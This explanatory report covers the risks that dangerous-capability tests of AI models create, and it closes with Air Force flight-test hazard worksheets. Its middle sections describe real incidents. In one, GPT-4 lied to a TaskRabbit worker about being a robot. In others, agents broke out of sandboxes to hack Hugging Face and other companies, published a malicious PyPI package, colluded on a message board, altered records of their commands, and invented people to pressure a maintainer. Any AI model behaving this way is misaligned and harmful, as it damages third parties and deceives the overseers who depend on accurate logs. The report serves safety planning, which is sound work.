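# Managing the Risks That Dangerous-Capability Tests of AI Models Themselves Create

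## What these tests are and why they carry risks of their own

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping a person make a weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs that companies train on very large amounts of text. They answer written requests and, with the right software, can operate a computer. Developers and governments use the test results to judge whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs first.

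Running such a test can itself do harm. The model may act on people or systems outside the test, and the leftover prompts, outputs and specially trained models may help someone who wants to misuse them. Test risk is the risk from running the test, whatever happens to the model afterwards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed harm during evaluation among the hazards of this work and gave the example of a deceptive message to one gig worker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) records larger examples from 2026, when models at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reached the internet from sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or test machines that should have kept them off it.

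Red-teaming, a related activity, means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses before somebody else does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People often use the word for any test of an AI model. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to this usage because it regards red-teaming as a single phase of a broader testing process. Red-teaming and dangerous-capability testing overlap in practice, since an evaluator who wants to see everything a model can do often has to get past its safeguards first.

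### Who runs the tests, and what a run is

Shevlane and colleagues describe three sources of evaluations: the developer's own staff, outside researchers given access by the developer, and independent auditors. The developer's staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Government institutes also test models. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Developers also hire specialists for particular tests. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts and contracted cybersecurity specialists to test the model on finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's public account of the model's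 risks.

Dangerous-capability tests nearly always use stand-in tasks. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as a measurement on "proxy tasks" that give evidence about a capability which would unlock severe harm. An evaluator can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's help would be enough. The evaluator can instead give the model multiple-choice questions on the subject, but then has to argue what the score implies about the danger.

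A run is one attempt by the model at one task. In the simplest kind, the model just answers a question. In an agent run, the model writes a command, software executes it on a server or in a browser and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The run ends when the model finishes, fails, or reaches a limit on time or money, or when somebody stops it. One run proves little because luck affects the result, so a test usually consists of many runs.

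Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. In a capability test, a refusal looks like failure and doesn't show the evaluator what the model could do for someone who got past it. Testers therefore often use a reduced-safeguard model, a version that runs without its usual refusals or filters. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) overrode refusals because they wanted to measure what their agents were able to do, not what they were inclined to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the more general point that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, which some researchers try to correct by testing "helpful-only" versions of a model or by giving it tools.

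Tools such as a search engine and a purchasing account let a model do things it could otherwise only describe. One of OpenAI's red-teamers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking suppliers' stock. The combined system found purchasable substitutes for a given compound, and the red-teamer ordered one, which arrived. The test could include a real delivery without causing harm in large part because the starting compound was a benign leukaemia drug.

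### ARC's test of GPT-4

The most discussed early case is the test of GPT-4 by ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team later became METR, an organisation that still does this work. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, and ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that allowed it to run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to new copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks OpenAI lists included carrying out a phishing attack on a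 particular person (sending a message that tricks them into revealing something like a password), installing a freely available language model on a new machine and making a workable overall plan. They also included hiding the model's traces on its server and getting people on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs, to do simple tasks for it.

ARC's researchers first had the model write plans and judged whether the plans could work. They then tested individual steps. The commands ran on a real cloud server, but the model could only propose actions. A researcher carried out or blocked each one and put the result back into the prompt. When the model made a mistake, the researchers sometimes corrected it to see whether it would then succeed or fail in a new way. The "victims" of the phishing task were friends who had agreed to take part, or ARC employees playing a role. The researchers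 only simulated some illegal or dangerous steps. They told the model that it had succeeded, for example that it now held someone's identity, and watched what it wrote next.

In the TaskRabbit task, the model needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker had not agreed to take part in a test. A researcher copied the model's messages into the chat, and the worker asked, half joking, whether this was a robot. The model, prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The press covered the episode, including Cox for Vice in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*. But Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, told Filan in *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the team had mostly been "messing around",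 and she broadly confirmed his recollection that the model had received a hint about using the worker.

So the exchange is weak evidence about GPT-4, but as an example of risk management it probably deserves more attention than ARC gave it. The supervising researcher was to take over if the model's messages might give the worker a negative or frustrating experience. A polite false excuse did not trigger that rule, and the researcher passed it on to the worker. The harm was slight, but the rule covered distress and not the deception of someone who did not know there was a test. The same team, Kinniment and colleagues, set a stricter rule for twelve new tasks in their December 2023 report. Those tests had to stop before contact with anyone who had not consented.

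ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources. OpenAI disclosed that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. Barnes told Filan that the team tried to allow for these limits by working around weaknesses it expected to disappear soon. For instance, GPT-4 handled web pages badly, so a human stood in for the browser. The model still failed at the next obstacle, which gave the negative result some margin of safety.

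### Three risks that move separately

Arguments about these tests often conflate three risks. Test risk is the risk that the test itself hurts someone, as it might have hurt the TaskRabbit worker. Deployment risk is the risk the model poses once people use it for real work, inside or outside the company. The third is the risk of a wrong result, which is worst when a dangerous model is judged safe. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, judged the risk of the GPT-4 test to be much lower than that of the deployment. He may well be right, but his comparison doesn't settle how one risk affects the other.

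In an invented case similar to ARC's phishing task, a developer wants to know whether its new model is good at phishing. The team could leave all the model's refusals in place, ask it for one message to a fictional person, and have staff grade the text. Or it could remove the refusals, give the model a working email account, let each run last two days, and have it target a volunteer who has agreed to be fooled at some point that month.

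The paper exercise can hardly hurt anyone, but it is likely to produce a refusal or one bland message, and the team may wrongly conclude that the model is bad at phishing. If the developer then releases the model with light safeguards, keeping test risk low will have raised deployment risk. With the live account, the model is more likely to reach a stranger, but the team is less likely to get a wrong result, and the release is safer if the developer acts on what it learns.

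There is no fixed relationship between the three. A developer that shelves the model after the test eliminates the deployment risk but has still taken the full risk of the test. A filter that blocks phishing requests in the finished product does not reduce the risk of a test run with the filter off. A badly designed test can be both dangerous and inaccurate, for example if the email account can reach anyone in the world but the volunteer's spam folder catches every message.

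### Hazard, control, and what remains

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In the live-account test, the hazard is an email account that can write to any address, connected to a model whose task is to deceive. The harm would be a stranger losing a password, and perhaps then money. Risk is the likelihood that the hazard causes harm, taken together with the severity of that harm. A control is anything the team does to lower either, such as having a researcher approve each message before it goes out. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

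Suppose, for illustration, that the team plans 200 runs and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model addresses a message to somebody other than the volunteer. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one stray message over the whole test is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the researcher catches nine stray messages in ten, the chance that one gets through falls to 1 in 10,000 per run and about 2% over the whole test. The residual risk is that 2% chance together with what such a message could do to the person who opens it.

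The figure is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds. If someone mistyped the volunteer's address at the start, the researcher will approve the same wrong address 200 times. Real teams also don't always check every step. Kinniment and colleagues had a human overseeing their agents but let some steps run without individual approval.

A team planning the test must first identify the hazards, including mundane ones such as the folder of persuasive phishing messages that will remain on a shared drive afterwards. It must then rate the hazards to decide which deserve effort, and reduce the risks with controls. Finally, someone with the authority to do so must either accept the remaining risk on the record or call off the test. The team has to repeat these steps because controls create hazards of their own. For example, the researcher who approves the messages now has a copy of every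 one. ARC reduced the risks by using role-played victims and keeping a human involved in each action. It is less clear who accepted the remaining risk, because in its account of the TaskRabbit task OpenAI does not name anyone who decided that deceiving a stranger was tolerable.

### Why a better test is often a more dangerous one

The features that make a test informative are largely the ones that make it hazardous, and realism is the obvious example. Barnes describes how evaluators start with a feared real-world event, identify the activities it would involve, and then design a task they can run. The task loses some of its real-world properties at this last step, not least because the model cannot be allowed to commit crimes. When ARC faked a success by telling the model that it had obtained someone's identity, no one lost an identity, but ARC learned nothing from that step about whether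 the model could have obtained one.

Persistence also makes a test both more informative and riskier. Barnes thinks the most realistic evaluation for a threat like self-replication might be a task that takes several weeks and thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. An evaluator needs to see whether a model keeps trying other routes after a failure, but a model that does so for three weeks has more chances to get through a weak point in the sandbox. Similarly, a model with reduced safeguards shows more of its capability in the test, but if it gets out, there are no refusals left to limit what it does or what people can do with it.

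*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, from "black-box" access with minimal information to "white-box" access, which opens up the model's inner workings. Wider access can reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that the test misses, but it also adds to the security problems. Charnock and colleagues think technical means and safeguards from other industries can probably contain those problems.

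There is real disagreement about how realistic these tests should be. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that after the recent containment failures they should not. It therefore recommends that evaluators publish the limits of their results alongside the scores. This is sensible, but it has a drawback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* already finds current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and making them less realistic will not fix that.

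However, a precaution can sometimes make a test both safer and more informative. When ARC's researcher operated the web browser for the model, a person saw each click before it happened, and the arrangement also made up for a weakness that would otherwise have cut the runs short. This worked because the runs were few and slow. A person could not relay every click for several hundred agents working through the night.

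## What happened when tests reached the outside world in 2026

OpenAI had far more agents than that running in July 2026, when some of them broke into another company's systems. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported their own cases. All of these tests measured how well models can attack computer systems, and all ran the models without some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. But the models reached the outside world in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through the boundary around their test, Anthropic's test environment never had one, and AISI had deliberately opened its own.

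### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that the company never meant to release and had trained to work persistently and collaborate with other agents. Both attempted ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software through a particular vulnerability. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber filters for the test, according to its technical report on the incident.

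OpenAI believed that each agent worked alone in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Agents that needed extra software could fetch it from an internal service, which OpenAI had set up so that the sandboxes would not have to contact outside sites. But all the agents shared this service, and it had previously unknown flaws. Some agents used it to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July some reached the internet through it.

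Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

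Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, in a separate attack from the one on Hugging Face. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Twelve days had passed since the first agents reached the internet, even though OpenAI had already repaired the same service once that month after agents compromised it. Hugging Face might have connected the incident to OpenAI by itself, since it had found the name of OpenAI's service during its own investigation.

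### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses them before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. Irregular, a contractor that builds such challenges, supplied the environment.

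The machines in the environment were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic believed they were offline and told the model so in the prompt. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic went through its records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents. These involved six runs, because four runs of one challenge had attacked the same company. The review also missed a batch of transcripts, and in August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that dated from January. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much wider search that followed. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million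 transcripts with signs of internet access, and one of Anthropic's Claude models reviewed them. The search found nothing else of similar severity.

The harm differed from one incident to the next:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic's July account mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Its September account adds that in one run the model deleted a user's account and downloaded users' chat histories.
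- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it. One of them leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic now thinks that all fifteen belonged to security firms, which install new packages in order to inspect them.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
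- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began looking and about three months after the earliest of them occurred. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to the test that had produced it.

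### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with one it already used. It tested seven models across the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the models.

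The institute expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but no similar control limited whom the agents could contact outside.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope (the targets and actions it permitted). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. When challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious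 of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

In ARC's TaskRabbit task, a researcher read each message before passing it on, but nobody was reading the messages of AISI's agent as it approached the maintainer. Scientific American reports that AISI regarded the sequence as its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

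AISI's security team caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because of luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have looked like one that was downloading tools. AISI published its account on 4 August, the same day a second independent tester reported incidents involving models from the same two developers, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

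### Why each failure needs a different remedy

OpenAI's agents broke through its test boundary using a previously unknown flaw, which a careful inspection of the settings before the test would probably not have found. A team therefore has to plan for the boundary to fail. It needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the same service as the first, monitoring to detect traffic that should not exist, and a way to stop all runs quickly. OpenAI similarly says that each security objective needs several independent controls. In its test, the isolation of a very large number of sandboxes depended on one shared service. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several controls or affects many test runs at once.

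Anthropic's models didn't have to break out of a sandbox, because the test environment had been left connected to the internet. A stronger sandbox connected in the same way would not have helped. The missing step was simply to check every route to the internet before the first run. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with watching the logs during the tests. Someone also needs to be responsible for the check, because a developer and a contractor can each have a reasonable but different understanding of the environment. The check has to cover what the prompt tells the model, too. Anthropic's models had been told that there was no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat every real system they came across as part of the test.

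AISI's set-up would have passed that check, because AISI intended the agents to have the connection. No agent broke out of the sandbox either, so a second layer of containment would not have protected the maintainer. When a team grants access on purpose, it has to ask what the access is for. Agents that need to download tools need to reach only the sites that host them, but AISI gave its agents the whole internet, even though it already used finer controls in all its other evaluations. The team also has to tell the model which actions are out of bounds. It then has to monitor what the agents do with the connection, because traffic alone is not a sign of a problem when traffic is allowed.

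The Meta case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* belongs with the breached or missing boundaries, since the model was meant to stay offline.

### Tasks that agents could not solve

Agents could get out because a boundary was missing or broken. In most of these cases, they looked for a way out while working on a task that they could not complete in the intended way.

OpenAI's figures are the clearest. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved in many attempts. Yet unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

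Some of the tasks that nobody had solved were impossible. METR, which investigated the incident independently, explains that the specified vulnerability sometimes could not be used to attack the software. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable, so a benchmark of this kind can easily end up with broken tasks.

The 93% probably reflects time as well as frustration, because an agent with a hopeless task keeps searching after others have finished and so has longer to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board, and it had given some of them far more than its products allow.

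Broken tasks also played a part in at least two of Anthropic's incidents. The internal research model lost its target because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours, while the model's run continued. The early version of Opus 4.6 disabled its target by mistake, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and eventually got into a stranger's machine. Opus 4.7's target still worked, but in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against it without success before finding the real company.

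To test how much the lack of an exit mattered, Anthropic replayed the research model's run from around the point where the target disappeared, changing only the instructions, which now let the model end a task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model gave up within four turns every time. This is good evidence that the team could have avoided that incident even with the internet connection open. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which decided to publish the malicious package within its first 70 actions, long before it had exhausted other routes.

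In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led agents to wrongly conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its scope. AISI doesn't treat the error as the whole explanation, because agents in other runs overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed.

Missing instructions also contributed. Anthropic did not specify in any of its four prompts which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, an instruction that had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

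OpenAI traces another part of the problem to training. In one training task, a model had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The model found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's later review found that models probed their surroundings beyond the permitted bounds more and more often during one of the training runs behind its research model. Knowing how a model earned its rewards therefore gives test planners some warning of what it will try when a test goes wrong.

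### The independent investigation of OpenAI's case

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check on OpenAI's account. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

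METR and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. They had done so within four hours, according to a summary published under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). But the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

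On METR's account, even if OpenAI had kept the answers off the internet, it would have done little to prevent what happened, because the agents were not trying to get the answers.

METR also reports that one agent assigned work to many others, and that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. This undermines the earlier phishing estimate's assumption that runs are independent. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others. Similarly, but on a small scale, an agent at AISI left public instructions that later agents found and used.

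In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had in some places made it appear that they ran a different command from the one they actually ran. METR saw only small-scale tampering. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements may be true if the two organisations mean different records, but a team that plans to reconstruct events from transcripts should not assume they are accurate.

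METR describes considerable limits to its investigation. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its editorial decisions.

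Readers disagreed about how independent this makes the result. One LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the same method would fail badly in a more dangerous case. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data when the first batch was inadequate. The investigation seems to be good evidence about what the agents did in that week of July, but it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI handled the incident well, because nobody asked METR to examine that.

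Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents. The first term is eight weeks, and METR gets access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. AISI also plans a review with METR. METR wants such inquiries to become routine, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones or at least check the results.

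### Infrastructure or behaviour?

In July Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, and they attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. On this view, the people who set up the environment made the important mistake, and setting it up correctly would have prevented the harm.

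Anthropic revised its conclusions on 9 September. Its second assessment found that the models showed biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also conceded that it should not have used what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that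 its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because if a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed it.

The model's behavior did change when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

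The behaviour of Opus 4.7 gives more support to the operational view. The model wrote openly that its target was a real company, and assumed that the organisers had arranged for the attack. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. But when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. One clear sentence about scope would probably have prevented the most serious damage Anthropic found in July.

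These experiments are limited because they draw on very few incidents, other models simulated some of the responses and graded most of the results, and many replays began with the model already misbehaving. Anthropic also built new simulated tests, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. But in those tests, the models that misbehaved had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The results are better evidence of how the models compare than of what any of them would do to a real company.

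OpenAI treats its own case as misaligned behaviour, but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That rarity is doubtful, because Anthropic and AISI both had persistent models and broken tasks in the same year, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR also found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was out of scope, so they cannot simply have been mistaken about their surroundings. However, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its commercial products. The behaviour therefore depends partly on how the team sets up the test.

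AISI's data come closest to a fair comparison of models, because several models were tested on the same two ranges with the same open internet access. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs (about 35%) and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the size of the difference between models is uncertain, but it suggests that the choice of model matters even when the environment stays the same.

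Both explanations therefore hold up. Anthropic still thinks that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and a more careful model would have done less damage in the environment Anthropic had. The isolation explanation is more useful to someone planning a test, because a team can check an internet connection beforehand but is running the test to find out how the model behaves. The research model that stopped when it recognised a real company seemed encouraging in July, but it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts when Anthropic replayed that moment, giving it up to ten further actions each time.

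## How flight testing keeps a hazard register

Flight testers also have to run a machine to find out how it behaves, and a wrong guess can kill the crew. The Air Force Test Center (2022), which tests aircraft and weapons for the US Air Force, has published its routine for preparing tests. The test team fills in a worksheet, called a test hazard analysis, for each hazard the test creates. Together the worksheets serve as the hazard register, a table of hazards with their causes, effects, ratings, controls and owners. An independent board reviews the worksheets, and a commander decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

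In an invented example, a team has mounted a new sensor pod under each wing of a two-seat jet that has been in service for years. The team wants to show that crews can fly the jet with the pods at up to 500 knots.

### From the test plan to a list of hazards

The team writes the test plan and the safety plan together, because how it flies the test is one of the controls on risk. The worksheets cover only test-unique hazards, which arise from the particular test. Any aircraft can hit a bird, and the ordinary rules of flying already deal with that risk, so bird strikes belong on the list only if the test makes them more likely, for instance by keeping the jet close to the ground for hours.

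Nobody has yet established what normal operation is for a brand-new aircraft, so all the hazards of its first tests count as test-unique. Much the same is true of a newly trained AI model.

To find the hazards, the team searches archived worksheets from similar tests, talks to people who have flown them, and reads the designers' safety analyses. For the pods, the team would find flutter in all three. Air flowing over a wing feeds energy into its vibrations. Up to a certain speed, the structure absorbs enough of that energy for the vibrations to die away, but above it they grow with each swing and can break the wing within seconds. A heavy pod changes how the wing vibrates and may lower that speed.

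### One worksheet, field by field

The fields below follow the Air Force form, but the entries are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wing flutter with the pods attached |
| Causes | (1) The computer model overestimates the flutter speed. (2) The pilot overshoots the planned speed. (3) A loose pod mounting changes how the wing vibrates. |
| Effects | The wing breaks, the aircraft crashes and the crew die. |
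| Minimising procedures | (1) The flutter engineer will compare the measurements with the prediction before clearing the next speed. (2) The second crew member will call out the speed 10 knots below each target. (3) The ground crew will measure the play in both mountings before every flight. |
| Emergency response | If the engineer calls "terminate" or the crew feel growing vibration, the pilot will close the throttle and climb gently to lose speed. If the wing fails, the crew will eject. |
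| Rating before controls | Catastrophic, Level B: High |
| Rating after controls | Catastrophic, Level D: Medium |

The worksheet describes how causes lead to a hazard and how the hazard leads to its effects. Minimising procedures are meant to prevent the hazard, such as flutter, and the emergency response is meant to keep flutter from ending in a crash. Beginners often enter the crash itself as the hazard, but by then the harm has happened and an emergency response can't prevent it.

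Each minimising procedure addresses a numbered cause, so a reviewer can easily see if a cause has no procedure. The Air Force Test Center also wants procedures that people can act on. They should use "will", "shall" or "must", and preferably state who does what and when. "Monitor vibration carefully" would fail because it doesn't assign anyone a task.

The team has to consider controls in a fixed order, from strongest to weakest. The best option is to design the test so that the hazard can't occur, or not to fly it. The second is to change the method so that the hazard is less likely or less harmful. The third is to add safety devices, such as a parachute that pulls an aircraft out of a spin, and the fourth is to use warning systems and live monitoring. Procedures and training, such as a written instruction to stay within limits, come last and are for cases where changing the design or the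 method is impractical.

### Build-up and the stop rule

The strongest control in the flutter test is a change of method called build-up, in which the team tests in small steps from the safest condition to the most dangerous. The team might begin at 350 knots, where the jet has already flown safely with similar loads, and increase speed in steps of 50 knots, then 25, then 10. At each speed the pilot taps the stick to shake the wing, and engineers on the ground measure how quickly the vibration dies away.

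The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly a vibration dies away. After *n* swings, the vibration has shrunk to about e^(−2πζ*n*) of its original size. Ten swings reduce it to 15% if ζ is 0.03, but only to 53% if ζ is 0.01. If ζ is below zero, the vibration grows. With ζ at −0.02 and eight swings a second, it doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The crew would have no time to discuss what to do, so they have to memorize a written emergency response before take-off.

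The team also checks the measurements against a stop rule, a condition written before the test that ends it when met. Here the flying might stop if ζ falls below 0.02, or if it is well below the prediction but still looks safe. Such a gap means that the model the team was using to choose its next step is wrong. The Air Force advises a more gradual build-up where predictions are missing or doubtful. The steps also get smaller near the limit, because damping sometimes falls steeply between two speeds.

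### Severity and probability

The team rates severity and probability separately, then looks up the combination in a risk matrix. Severity means the most reasonable credible outcome with the controls in place, not the worst imaginable one. The grid below combines the Air Force Test Center's bands and ratings with the wider Air Force's names for the probability levels.

| Probability of a mishap during the test | Catastrophic: death, loss of an aircraft, or $2.5 million or more | Critical: severe injury or damage, $600,000 to $2.5 million | Marginal: minor injury or damage, $60,000 to $600,000 | Negligible: superficial injury, under $60,000 |
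|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent: over 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| B, Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| C, Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| D, Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Medium | Low | Negligible | Negligible |
| E, Improbable: under one in a million | Low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, uses the same four severity categories and five probability levels, and adds a sixth probability level, "Eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. According to AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management*, a guide to US defence purchasing, users of the standard choose the severity category based on the potential for death or injury, environmental impact or monetary loss. The test centre handles environmental impact on a separate form, except for clean-up costs.

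The two schemes also measure probability over different periods. The standard's levels refer to the life of an item. Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?* describes a Probable event as one that will occur several times during that life. The test centre measures probability over the period for which a commander accepts the risk. A fault that is Probable over a jet's 30 years in service may be Remote over a dozen test flights.

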